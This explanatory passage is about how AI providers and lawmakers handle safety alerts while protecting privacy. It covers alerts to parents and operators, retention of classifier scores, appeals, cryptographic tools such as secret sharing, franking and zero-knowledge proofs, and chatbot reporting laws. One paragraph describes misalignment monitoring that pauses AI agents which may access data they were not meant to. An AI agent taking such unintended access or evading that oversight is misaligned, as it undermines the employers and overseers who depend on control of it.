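A mother who receives a ChatGPT alert knows who wrote the messages but not what they said, while an investigator who sees an email under a pseudonym can read it but doesn't know who wrote it. Hiding the name makes it harder for the investigator to favour a friend, but if an employee is in danger, someone has to learn who they are in order to help.

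The words may also reveal who wrote them. Suppose a message shows that its writer, at a company of 500, works in a department with a tenth of the staff and has just come back from parental leave, as one employee in 50 has. On average, only one person fits both descriptions.

In Bărbulescu v. Romania (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered an employer's reading of an engineer's private messages. The company had banned personal use of its computers and accused him of using a work messaging account for private chats. When he denied it, the company produced 45 pages of his messages, including intimate ones to his fiancée, and dismissed him. The court ruled that Romania had failed to protect his private life. It said the Romanian courts should have asked, among other things, whether the company had warned him that it might read his messages and whether it could have used a less intrusive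 method. A list of when he sent messages, and to whom, might have settled the dispute without revealing what he wrote.

OpenAI sends employers a different kind of alert, which concerns AI agents (systems that carry out tasks such as moving files). As OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains, the company may stop an agent that seems to have misunderstood its instructions. The employee can usually read why the agent was paused and, where the option is available, let it continue. The owner of the employer's workspace can also receive an alert about the pause. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a flag does not establish that the user broke any rule, but a manager who saw an employee's account connected with "potentially unintended data access" could easily assume that the employee had broken one.

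### What providers tell an operator

Suppose a tutoring company builds a homework app on OpenAI's model and attaches the scrambled identifier mentioned earlier to a student's requests. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends making this identifier from her username or email address with a hash function, which turns it into a fixed string of characters. This doesn't fully hide who she is, because anyone with a list of email addresses could hash each one and look for a match. It would be safer for the company to give each student a random number and keep the list of names and numbers itself.

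If OpenAI warns the company about the student, the first message contains only a case number, according to OpenAI's *Webhook Events*. The company uses that number to look up the case record. OpenAI's *Safety* says the record contains the date, the student's identifier, whether this is a warning or a deactivation, and a reason, which may be blank. Unlike an alert about an agent, the record has no reference number for a particular request, so the company can identify the student but not the message that prompted the warning. If she had sent 600 requests that month and an employee spent 20 seconds on each, checking them all would take more than three hours.

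Other notices concern a single request, so the operator knows at once which words caused the problem. Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock, cloud services that give operators access to AI models, offer filters that return their results with the model's answer.

| Notice to the operator | Category | Severity | User or request | Count of flags | User's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI warning about a user | Only if the reason gives it | No | Scrambled identifier | No | No |
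| OpenAI alert about an agent | Yes | No | Request number | No | No |
| OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* error | Yes | No | The request that failed | No | Operator already has them |
| Azure content filter | Yes | Four levels, from safe to high | The request checked | No | Operator already has them |
| Bedrock Guardrails filter | Yes | Confidence, from none to high | The request checked | No | Operator already has them |

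The filters help an operator supervise its own users, but the provider also runs separate checks for abuse that can lead it to act against the operator. Azure tells a customer when it detects possible abuse, and Amazon may ask a Bedrock customer to explain how it is using the service. Neither notice replaces the operator's own records. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* advises operators to store an ID for every request so that they can find a violation in their own systems. It also advises Bedrock customers to set up private storage for prompts and replies.

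An operator that leaves out user identifiers protects individual users, but one person's behaviour can then affect everyone's access. If OpenAI detects enough suspicious cybersecurity activity from such an operator, it may suspend the whole organisation's access. If the operator includes identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

A large operator could also reach a threshold through errors alone. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one request in 100,000. An operator with 10,000 requests a day would get a false flag every ten days, while one with two million would get 20 a day. Limiting the share of requests flagged, rather than the number, would avoid penalising the larger operator for its size. For its GPT-5 model, OpenAI sends a warning email when an organisation "repeatedly" reaches high-risk thresholds, and usually cuts off access if this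 continues for more than seven days. OpenAI does not say how many flags this takes, so an operator can't tell how close it is to the limit.

### A score with no words behind it

Some businesses have a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the provider does not normally store their prompts or the model's replies. Anthropic still keeps the results from its safety classifiers under these agreements, to enforce its usage policy. It can also store the text when needed to obey the law or combat misuse. OpenAI probably keeps its classifier results too, though it is less explicit. It removes customers' content from its abuse logs but describes classifier results as separate data derived from that content.

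Suppose the tutoring company has such an agreement and deletes its own logs after 30 days. In March, a classifier gives a high score to a student's question about explosives. In June, the provider notices several high scores and warns the company. If nobody has stored the question, no human reviewer can read it to tell whether the student was planning to cause harm or revising for a chemistry exam.

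A copy of the messages on the student's laptop might not settle the dispute. The company would have to show that she had sent those exact words, and cryptography could help with that. The provider would also need the same version of the classifier, since a newer one might give a different score. A driver with a positive drug test is better off, because the laboratory still has the sample and can retest it.

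Ordinary business accounts have a milder version of this problem. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* lists the same retention limits for them as for consumer accounts, so Anthropic may still have the scores five years after erasing the flagged text. Old scores can help a provider recognise someone who returns after a long gap, but a score that nobody can check against the text is poor grounds for a ban. The provider could use it as a reason to look more closely at new requests, and act only on what it finds in those.

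Azure customers who qualify can opt out of having Microsoft's staff read their prompts. Microsoft warns that it may detect abuse less accurately without this review, but it still notifies these customers of possible abuse and expects them to respond.

OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for some models, after written notice. Under one alternative, OpenAI keeps their content encrypted, and its staff may not read it unless the law requires them to. Under another, for severe risks, it may keep flagged content and have people review it. The second is worse for privacy, but it leaves a wrongly accused customer with evidence it can use to defend itself.

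### Letting the customer check its own flags

OpenAI and Anthropic have both looked for a way to preserve the evidence without holding it themselves. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, described earlier, the customer can read the full alert while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity. Anthropic is introducing a similar arrangement in phases. According to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage, and automated systems check a rolling window of activity for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen passwords. The systems send flags straight to the customer, whose own staff investigate.

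The arrangement matters because Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires the company to keep prompts and replies from its most capable models for at least 30 days, since some misuse shows up only across many requests. Eligible businesses can use zero retention for their internal applications until the new system is ready.

Customers asked for their own reviewers partly because rules can restrict who may see legal documents or drug-safety reports. These reviewers also know the work, so a bank's security team, for example, can tell an authorised test of its defences from an attack far more easily than an outsider can.

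However, they are not independent. The bank and Anthropic both want to find out if a thief is using the bank's password, but if the bank's own managers are misusing the model, the people who check the flag work for those managers. Medical review officers face a similar problem because employers pay for the testing programme, but federal rules set out how the officers must reach a verdict. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* pointed out that neither company had published specific criteria for what it would treat as a cyberattack or as unsafe.

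Under this system, the person who reads an employee's flagged work messages to Claude may be a colleague rather than a stranger at Anthropic. This protects the bank's secrets, but the employee might have preferred that a stranger read them.

### Correcting a wrong flag

How easily someone can correct a mistake depends largely on who has the evidence and whether that person has to listen.

| | Worker with a positive drug test | Employee flagged by monitoring software | End user of an operator's app | Operator |
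|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Frozen sample | Messages held by the employer | Her messages, if she or the app kept them | Its own logs, if it kept them |
| Chance to explain beforehand | Yes, to a doctor | Depends on the employer and local law | Depends on the operator | Often, after a warning |
| Second check | Another laboratory | Internal complaint, union or court | Ask the operator to raise it | Appeal to the provider |

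The end user is probably in the weakest position. She may see only an error message, and may not know which company's model the app uses. If she writes to the provider, it can't easily tell which scrambled identifier is hers. Even an operator that takes her side may be unable to restore her access. OpenAI completely blocks identifiers for high-confidence violations, and it cannot currently unblock them. The operator could give her a new identifier, but OpenAI also asks operators to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

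An operator has more options. OpenAI asks customers who think a block is mistaken to send the exact message they received, the time, the request number if they have it, and a short description of the task with private details removed, so they can contest a flag without sharing everything. Anthropic puts a "Request a review" button on the screen users see when an organisation is on hold.

These routes may still be slow or uninformative. In April 2026 a company lost access to more than 60 Claude accounts at once and complained that it could appeal only through an online form. Anthropic later restored the accounts, and Tom's Hardware reported that the only apparent explanation was a false alarm.

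From July to December 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about one for every 31 appeals. These figures cover all users, not only operators. The other bans were not necessarily correct, because many people never appeal, and someone who doesn't know which message caused a ban can't explain that message.

Even an operator that keeps good records may be unable to find what triggered an alert. *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a business that lost its access and had its appeal refused without learning what OpenAI had found. The business suspected that someone had stolen one of its keys, the secret codes that let software use its account. The post gives only the company's side. But if a thief did send the requests, only OpenAI would have a record of them,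 because they would not appear in the company's own logs. Telling the company when the requests were sent and which key was used would have let it check for a theft, without revealing what the requests contained.

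## Keeping the content hidden and the flag checkable

A mother who receives an alert from ChatGPT can't see her daughter's messages because OpenAI has decided not to show them. The company could change that policy, and an employee with access to the messages could ignore it. Cryptography and specialised hardware can make the messages harder to reveal. They can also preserve evidence so that someone can check a flag later.

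| Design | What it hides | What people must still trust | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing | A key or file, from anyone with too few pieces of it | Holders of the pieces not to combine them improperly | Common for protecting keys; Apple abandoned a plan to use it for detecting abuse images |
| Message franking | An encrypted chat, from the platform, until a recipient reports a message | The platform's stamp on each message | Facebook |
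| Zero-knowledge proof | The text, the classifier or both, from whoever checks the result | The mathematics and the software | Prototypes only, for large language models |
| Protected hardware | The text, from the company's own staff | The chip maker and the code inside | A few small AI companies; OpenAI is testing it |
| Sealed storage | Flagged text, from everyone, until an approved opening | The people who hold the keys | Apparently no consumer chatbot |

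### Secret sharing and Apple's image matching

Secret sharing splits a secret into pieces, called shares. A fixed number of shares recovers the secret, and any smaller number reveals nothing about it.

Suppose the secret is 7. A random number, here 3, is the slope of a line, f(x) = 7 + 3x, whose value at zero is the secret. One person gets f(1) = 10 and another gets f(2) = 13. Together they can see that the line rises by 13 − 10 = 3 at each step, so its value at zero must be 10 − 3 = 7.

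The person with only the 10 doesn't know the slope. A slope of 3 would make the secret 7, and a slope of 4 would make it 6. With ordinary positive numbers, she would still learn that the secret is no more than 10. To prevent this, all the arithmetic is modulo 17, so counting restarts at 0 after 16. A slope of 12 would then make the secret 10 − 12 = −2, which is 15 modulo 17. Each of the 17 equally likely slopes gives a different secret, so she learns nothing about the secret from the 10. Likewise, a person with only the 13 learns nothing about it.

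A scheme can require 30 shares instead of two by replacing the line with a curve that has 29 random coefficients. Thirty points determine the curve, but with only 29, any secret is still possible.

Apple planned to use this method to find known child abuse images among photos people upload to iCloud, its online storage. Apple (2021) described the steps in a security review of the design. The phone would turn each photo into a short code that stays the same if someone crops or resizes the picture. It would compare the code with an encrypted list of codes for known abuse images, then attach an encrypted "safety voucher" to the upload. The phone could not determine whether the photo had matched.

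Each matching photo would give Apple's servers one share of a key. The servers could not open any voucher until an account reached a threshold of about 30 matches, and then they could open only the vouchers for the matching photos. Apple's reviewers would then look at a low-resolution copy of each match before reporting the account to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for such reports. The phone would also send some dummy vouchers, so that Apple could not count the matches on an account below the threshold.

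The threshold mainly protected against errors. Apple found three false matches in 100 million ordinary photos, but it planned for a much worse rate of one in a million. At that rate, about one in ten people with 100,000 photos would have at least one false match. If false matches were independent, the chance of 30 in one account would be far below Apple's limit of one in a trillion. But they might not be, since someone could take 30 nearly identical pictures of the same scene.

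Flags on chats are even less independent, so a teenager who writes dark fiction could pass any threshold with harmless messages. Matching also works only for images that someone has already identified, while most messages are new. A company can't wait for a thirtieth message from someone who is planning to end her life tonight. The experts in the study by Yu and colleagues wanted alerts about patterns, so a low threshold, such as three flagged conversations in a month, might suit them.

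Critics of Apple's plan mostly accepted the mathematics but worried that a government could press the company to add other images to the list, such as political ones. To guard against this, Apple would have used only codes that at least two child-safety organisations, under different governments, had submitted independently. It would also have published a fingerprint of the list so that auditors could confirm that nobody had added anything. Apple never put the plan into use and had scrapped it by 2023, according to *A (late) Layman’s Overview of the Technology Behind Apple’s CSAM Detection*.

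Apple's shelved notice to parents would have been easier to check. It would have left out the picture, but a parent could have looked at the picture on the child's phone to see whether the software had made a mistake.

### Message franking

In an end-to-end encrypted chat, only the sender and the recipient can read the messages. If the recipient reports a threat, the platform can't normally tell whether she received it or made it up. Message franking solves this in four steps:

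1. The sender's app uses a random key to compute a fingerprint of the message. It sends the message and the key in encrypted form, with the fingerprint outside the encryption.
2. The platform stamps the fingerprint with the time and the sender's account, without being able to read the message.
3. The recipient's app checks the fingerprint against the message, and rejects the message if they don't match.
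4. If she reports the message, her app sends the platform the text, the random key and the stamp. The platform computes the fingerprint again and checks its own stamp.

The sender therefore can't send a threat that would later fail the check, and the recipient can't frame him for something he never wrote. The platform learns only what she reports. Facebook introduced the method in its Secret Conversations, though other encrypted services may lack it, according to *Outside Looking In* (2022).

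*SoK* (2022), a survey of moderation in encrypted systems, describes an attack on message franking that made reports about attachments fail. Most versions of franking verify messages one at a time, so a recipient could report a threat and leave out the messages that show it was a joke. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (2025) extends the method from single messages to longer exchanges.

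ChatGPT conversations are not end-to-end encrypted, since OpenAI's systems have to read them. But a similar stamp could help when a provider has erased a flagged message and kept only the score. The provider would stamp the fingerprint when it raised the flag, and the user's app would keep the message and the random key. If the user later disputed the flag, they could prove exactly which words had triggered it. The provider would have to erase its copy of the key, or it could guess at the message until a guess matched the fingerprint.

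The alert to her mother could include the stamp too. If the girl said the software had misread her play, she could show her mother the lines, and her mother's phone could confirm that they were the ones flagged. She could still show one harmless message and hide a worse one, so the alert would also need to give the number of flagged messages.

A hostile parent could use the same check against the teenager. He could demand the flagged words, and she could not satisfy him with something harmless. Message franking has a milder version of this problem. *SoK* (2023), a later survey, explains that senders can no longer deny their messages to the moderator, but can still deny them to outsiders who don't know the moderator's key. An alert with a checkable stamp would remove that protection within the family. A company could reduce the risk by adding the stamp only if the teenager asked for it after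 a false alarm.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. For an alert, the statement might be that a message with a particular fingerprint scored above 0.9 on a classifier with a particular fingerprint. An auditor or a parent's computer could check the proof without seeing the message or learning how the classifier works.

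To make the proof, the company turns the classifier's calculation into a very long list of equations and commits itself to all the numbers in them. It must then answer questions at random points that it couldn't predict when it committed. Random checks work because two different lines cross at most once. Modulo 17, a false line agrees with the true one at no more than one of 17 points, so a single random check catches it at least 16 times in 17. Real systems use far larger numbers, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the comparable chance of error at about one in 10³¹. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the company also mixes in random numbers so that its answers reveal nothing about the message.

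The time needed to produce a proof has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) reports that a 2024 system took 803 seconds to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that can prove which model wrote a reply. Anthropic tested it on a model with 400 billion parameters. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes), according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

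*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, a data-centre chip. The proof of a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. The GPU cost is 72 to 94 times the normal amount. Without a GPU, proving is slow even for a tiny model. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured about 104 seconds to prove 16 tokens on GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019.

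Sable takes 92.5 seconds and costs about 6.4 cents to prove a 4,096-token request on a 32-billion-parameter model. If proving a classifier's result cost the same, the company in the earlier worked example could prove all 1,714 of its weekly alerts per million users for about $110 a week. Proving that it had also checked every message it did not flag would cost about $640,000 a week per million users, assuming each user sends ten messages a week. Both totals would be higher if the proofs had to hide the text, because Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. So proofs are affordable for checking alerts, but not yet for showing that a company ran its classifier on every message.

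None of these systems fully meets the needs of an alert. FlashProve hides the model, but the person checking the proof has the prompt and the reply. The variant in *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) leaves out separate classifiers in its first version, though Song explains that a company could commit to a classifier the same way it commits to a model. To save money, the variant checks only a random sample of the calculation, and by default it may accept a reply even if the provider skipped almost half the work. That is probably good enough to catch a company that secretly uses a cheaper model. It's much less suitable for a classifier, because a small change to a single score can decide whether a parent gets an alert.

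Sable and FlashProve check everything, but they need a version of the model that uses whole numbers. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version picked the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. A company would therefore have to use the whole-number version to raise the flags. Otherwise, one version might flag a message close to the threshold when the other doesn't.

A valid proof shows that the program ran correctly, but its classification can still be wrong. If the classifier gives a school play a score of 0.93, the proof will be valid and the alert will be a false alarm. In the earlier example, the company could attach a valid proof to all 11,335 flags, and 9,985 of them would still be wrong.

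The company could also write a threatening message itself and give a valid proof that the message scored 0.93. A stamp made at the time of sending, as in message franking, would help rule this out if the user's own app had computed the fingerprint. With such a stamp, a proof could, for example, show an employee whether a provider had invented her score or lowered the threshold only for her, without either side publishing the message or the classifier.

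### Protected hardware

A cheaper option is to run the classifier where the company's own staff can't see what it reads. Some processors have a sealed-off area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner cannot normally read. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how AI companies use it. The hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the exact code running inside. The user's app can compare this with the code's published fingerprint before it sends an encrypted message. For an alert, the code could release only a category and a severity.

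Smaller AI companies such as Phala and NEAR AI already sell this kind of privacy. On 25 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it was testing this too, with a small group of business customers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*).

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing uses the same idea of restricted access in its safety checks. CDO Magazine reported that OpenAI's staff have no copy of the customer's keys. The system is only for businesses, and it makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review and reporting, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

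Users of protected hardware have to trust the chip maker instead of the AI company. Song lists possible points of failure, including the chip maker's root keys, its firmware, and side channels, which are clues such as timing that leak while the chip works. Recent failures have had more ordinary causes. Miller describes a breach at Phala, where a server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the hardware worked as intended, but an attacker exploited a flaw in the software inside it. An outside company had reported part of that weakness in its reviews as early as August, three months before the attack, but missed the rest.

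An attestation identifies the code but can't show that it is safe, so someone has to read the code. Miller found that the software these companies rely on had been professionally audited only once, in 2025. The code also changes. If a user's app accepts every new version automatically, a company could release one that copies messages to its staff. Public logs of each version would at least let outsiders discover this later.

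The main difficulty with alerts about suicide is that human reviewers have to read the messages. Without this review, most of the alerts in the worked example would be false. As a compromise, the hardware could release only flagged messages to reviewers. They would then see some messages from about 11,000 of every million users and could not browse anyone else's. A parent would get the same alert as before, but her daughter would have a technical guarantee that staff could not read her other conversations.

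Appeals are harder, because nobody can re-examine a disputed flag if the hardware erases the text after checking it. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's team for this work, lists appeals among the unsolved problems, along with incidents and software updates.

### Sealed storage

When the classifier flags messages, the system could encrypt them together with the score, the time and the classifier's version. It would then split the key among several holders and erase every other copy of the messages.

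Suppose the provider, an independent appeals body and the user each hold a share, and opening the record takes any two shares. With the line from the earlier example, their shares would be 10, 13 and 16. In an appeal, the user and the appeals body would combine their shares, so the provider could not stop them from opening the record. A court could order the provider and the appeals body to open it without the user. An auditor would also need two holders to agree.

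Splitting the key also reduces the risk of loss and theft. If each holder independently has a 5% chance of losing its share, the chance that at least two lose theirs, which would make the record unreadable, is about 0.7%. If each share has a 5% chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief gets enough of them is also about 0.7%. A single key would have a 5% chance of being lost and a 5% chance of being stolen.

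A log would record the time of every opening, the reason for it and who took part, but none of the text. Each entry would include a fingerprint of the previous one, so nobody could delete an entry without breaking the chain. The appeals body would regularly publish the latest fingerprint to stop the provider from rewriting the whole log. The user would receive notice of each opening unless a court ordered secrecy.

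The closest option appears to be one that OpenAI is developing for business customers. OpenAI would store their content on its own servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls. This would protect the customer's secrets from OpenAI, but the customer could presumably open the records alone and read an employee's messages.

Sealed storage has limits. A log can record that someone opened a file, but not that they photographed the screen. Two holders could also collude. The system seals a record only when it raises a flag, so a missed case would leave nothing to open.

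Sealing may also keep messages that the company would otherwise have deleted, giving courts and parents more to request. A second key would not cancel any right a parent has under California's new law to request the conversation behind an alert. Where the law allows, the holders should destroy their shares once the appeal period ends, and the provider should erase the score on the same day so that no flag stays on record after the evidence for it is gone.

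### When the company sells the conversations

A company that refuses to show parents any of a chat can still sell its whole chat archive later. Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters for weeks or months, stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and planned to auction its assets, including those conversations.

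Character.AI's auction, set for 1 December, was to include the chats of 2.1 million minors. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attorneys general accuse the company of breaking its word to users. The only bidder it had disclosed was a company that was one day old when it was selected. Officials said the sale would include explicit conversations with children, according to *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat* (Bell, 2026). *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella) reports that the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale. Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, complained that the company was offering children's "innermost thoughts and deepest fears" to the highest bidder.

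Sealing the flagged messages would not have protected users from such a sale, because the rest of the archive would still have been readable. Deleting old chats would have worked, but a companion that remembers its users needs some record of what they said. Character.AI could instead have encrypted each user's history with a key kept on that user's device, and decrypted it only inside protected hardware during a conversation. If a buyer changed the software to copy the chats, the software's fingerprint would also change, and users' devices could then withhold the key.

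The flags would need the same protection. A list of accounts labelled "self-harm" contains none of the users' words, but an insurer or a blackmailer could still use it.

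## Public figures and outside audits

A company can publish how many alerts it sends, how often they are wrong and how late they arrive while keeping every message and alert private. Several American states will soon require chatbot companies to report each year how often their chatbots refer users to a crisis service, but a referral is a different event from an alert.

### California's yearly count

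The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies that offer companion chatbots to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from 1 July 2027. Each report must give the number of crisis referrals issued in the previous calendar year and describe the company's procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts and for preventing harmful replies about suicide. The office will post data from the reports on its website.

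The reports may not contain identifiers or any personal information about users. The law also limits them to "only the information listed", so a company that wanted to disclose how many parents it had alerted, or how many of those alerts were false, would have to publish those figures elsewhere.

The referral count will be hard to interpret because the law doesn't require a company to report how many people received the referrals, how old they were, or how many users it has. One person who sees a helpline number 20 times adds 20 to the total. The law also doesn't specify whether to count only users in California.

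Suppose one company reports two million referrals and another reports 200,000. The first may have ten times as many users, users in greater distress, or a chatbot that mentions helplines too readily. In the Common Sense Media test, ChatGPT sometimes offered a crisis resource when experts saw no need for one, which would raise the total. A company whose software missed most people in danger would report a low number and could look safer than its competitors.

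### Similar duties in other states

*Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) compares California's law with newer ones in Oregon and Washington, which take effect on 1 January 2027. Colorado and Hawaii have since passed their own.

| State | Where the figures go | When | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Suicide Prevention | Yearly from July 2027 | The office posts data |
| Oregon | The company's website | By 31 December each year | Yes |
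| Washington | The company's website and app | No fixed date; covers the previous calendar year | Yes |
| Colorado | Attorney general's office | Yearly from July 2027 | The state publishes the reports |
| Hawaii | Department of Health | Yearly from January 2028 | The law doesn't require it |

The Hawaii Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026) follows California's wording closely, including the rule that a report may contain only the listed items.

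Companies may count different things even where the states ask for the same number. Washington includes eating disorders under self-harm. Oregon covers only chatbots that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and keep up a personal dialogue. Gluck thinks the broader definitions in California and Washington may cover general-purpose assistants, so a company could have to report in those two states but not in Oregon.

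Colorado came closest to asking whether detection works. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), in the version the House amended on 20 April, let the attorney general require any further figures needed to judge how effective and reliable a company's safeguards were. Those figures could have included error rates. It is unclear whether the enacted law kept this power. Its official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), mentions only information about the company's protocol. In *HB 26-1263* (2026), which estimates the law's cost to the state, the Colorado Legislative Council Staff expects the attorney general's department to collect and publish the reports with its existing budget, so the staff evidently does not foresee much investigation.

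### Audits under California's SB 1119

SB 1119, the California law with the clause on notifying parents, also requires independent audits. A company that lets children use its companion chatbot must have an audit by 1 January 2029, or before it first releases the chatbot if that is later, and then every two years. It also needs an audit before releasing a major change that its own risk assessment links to greater danger for children. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, including many that make smaller companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

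The auditor must describe the company's controls for meeting the crisis rules, any serious departures from them, and the tests the company ran to see whether its safeguards work. Alerts to parents fall within those rules. The law doesn't require an error rate, so an auditor could accurately report that a company had followed its procedures even if its classifier had missed half the children in danger.

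Lawmakers wrote two versions of the audit section, and a separate law about auditors, AB 1405, determines which one applies. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that the law passed on 9 September. It should take effect in January 2027, and the shorter version would then apply. The longer version would have required the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury and set out the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. AB 1405 instead requires a signed statement that the auditor followed the law's rules, and it bars auditors with a financial or business interest that could impair their independence. From January 2029, only auditors on a state register may carry out the audits it covers. The first audits are due by the same date, so an unregistered auditor could still do one shortly before.

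Few people will see the full audit report. Within 30 business days, the company sends the attorney general a summary, and a company officer confirms that it is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. Within 90 days, the company posts its own "high-level" summary on its website, the only account the public will see. The attorney general can obtain the full report only for cause. The company may redact trade secrets and private details from it, and the report then stays confidential.

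An earlier version of SB 1119 would have revealed more than the final law does. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the June text required yearly audits, with the reports going to the attorney general, who could have shared them with researchers under confidentiality agreements. Researchers could also have applied for anonymised, grouped audit data. The attorney general would have published an annual report with recommendations for parents and companies. Successive CalMatters summaries show that amendments removed the annual report, and the final law gives researchers no access either.

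The final law kept a way for the public to report problems. From July 2027 companies must let outsiders report child-safety incidents to them, and by January 2028 the attorney general must open a similar channel for complaints. A mother who learns that her daughter wrote about suicide for weeks without setting off an alert could use either. These reports may become the best official evidence of missed cases, but they will cover only cases that someone discovers. The June version would also have let people read other reports made to a company, which might have helped that mother see whether her daughter's case was unusual.

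### Europe's reports and database

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services, except the smallest, to publish a report on their moderation at least once a year. If they use automated tools, the report must include indicators of the tools' accuracy and possible rate of error, which the American states mostly do not require. The largest platforms must report twice a year and break these indicators down by official EU language, which could reveal a classifier that works well in English but badly in Estonian.

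An error rate means little unless the company explains how it measured the rate. In Anthropic's figures on banned accounts, mentioned earlier, the 1,700 reversals amount to 0.1% of all bans but 3.3% of appeals. Neither percentage is the true error rate, because most banned users never appealed.

Platforms must also send the European Commission a short statement of reasons whenever they remove a post, suspend an account or impose another restriction. The Commission publishes these statements in a searchable database. They contain no personal data, but each gives a category, the grounds for the decision and whether software was involved. The database is similar in principle to a public collection of millions of content-free alerts.

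Platforms have filled in the forms inconsistently. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, examined all 353 million records that eight large social networks submitted in the first 100 days. They compared the records with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent. X, formerly Twitter, had the worst inconsistencies. Drolsbach and Pröllochs, in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, studied 156 million records from two months. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X. One of the most common reasons across platforms was that the content fell outside the "scope of the platform service", a category so broad that it reveals almost nothing about what was wrong.

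Both studies cover the database's first months, and platforms may have improved since. But a public table of chatbot alerts would have the same problem if one company filed purging under "self-harm" and another filed it under "disordered eating". Regulators would need to define the categories before collecting the numbers.

The Act would reveal little about alerts even if it clearly covered chatbots. Companies write a statement of reasons to explain a restriction, and emailing a teenager's mother is not a restriction. A company could also argue that software looking for distress is not moderating content, because writing about suicidal thoughts doesn't break any rules.

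### Publishing summaries of private conversations

Totals give no idea of what people were talking about when the software went wrong. Anthropic built a system called Clio, which it described in December 2024, to summarise large numbers of private conversations without having its staff read them. It works in stages:

1. A model writes a short description of each conversation and leaves out identifying details.
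2. Software groups similar descriptions together.
3. A model gives each group a title and a summary, and arranges the groups under broader headings.
4. The system discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the remaining summaries for private information.

An analyst using Clio might learn that several thousand people had asked for help with a short story about grief, but not who they were. Anthropic tested Clio on invented conversations with known topics, and Clio reconstructed how common each topic was with 94% accuracy.

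Anthropic also compared Clio's groups with the flags from its safety classifiers, which is an easy way to look for mistakes. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people working on their own CVs and players discussing combat in Dungeons & Dragons. They had also missed some harmful requests for translation. A company that sends alerts to parents could use the same method to check whether its false alarms mostly concerned school plays, and publish the answer.

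Minimum group sizes protect people because a fact about 1,000 accounts reveals little about any one of them. But a determined person can get around the minimum. Suppose a company publishes only groups of at least 1,000 accounts, and a man wants to know whether his wife has asked about a rare illness. He could open 999 accounts and ask about the illness from each. If the group then appeared, he would know that at least one other person had asked. Readers can also learn about individuals by subtracting one published count from another. If one table shows 60 alerts among a town's teenagers and another shows 59 among its teenage girls, readers learn that one alert was about a boy.

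Later work has tried to close these gaps. In *Urania* (2025), Google researchers built a similar system with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's data changes the chance of any published result only slightly. For a simple count, a company can achieve this by adding a random number to the count before publishing it. If each person can add at most one to the count, a typical setting would keep the published number within three of the true one about 95% of the time. The random number would make no practical difference to a total of 1,714 alerts, but it would hide whether a small town had one alert or none.

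Anthropic has continued to use Clio for published research, including a 2025 study that found 2.9% of Claude conversations were for emotional support. However, Clio's minimum group size makes missed cases harder to find. If only 150 people in a million are in danger and unflagged, and they write about it in different ways, they may never form a group large enough to meet that minimum.

### Why counting alerts cannot reveal missed cases

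In the earlier worked example, the company sent 1,714 alerts, 71% of them correct, and missed 285 of the 1,500 people in danger. Suppose instead that 3,000 users were in danger and the classifier caught 45% of them, not 90%. It would still correctly flag 1,350 people, and reviewers would still pass 1,215 of them. The number of false alerts would barely change. The company could publish nearly the same total and share of correct alerts, even though it had missed 1,785 people.

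The Veterans Health Administration could count the suicide deaths its model missed because it eventually learns which of its patients have died. A chatbot company rarely learns what happened to a user who stopped writing, so it has to review conversations its software did not flag to estimate how many people it misses.

### Reading messages that nobody flagged

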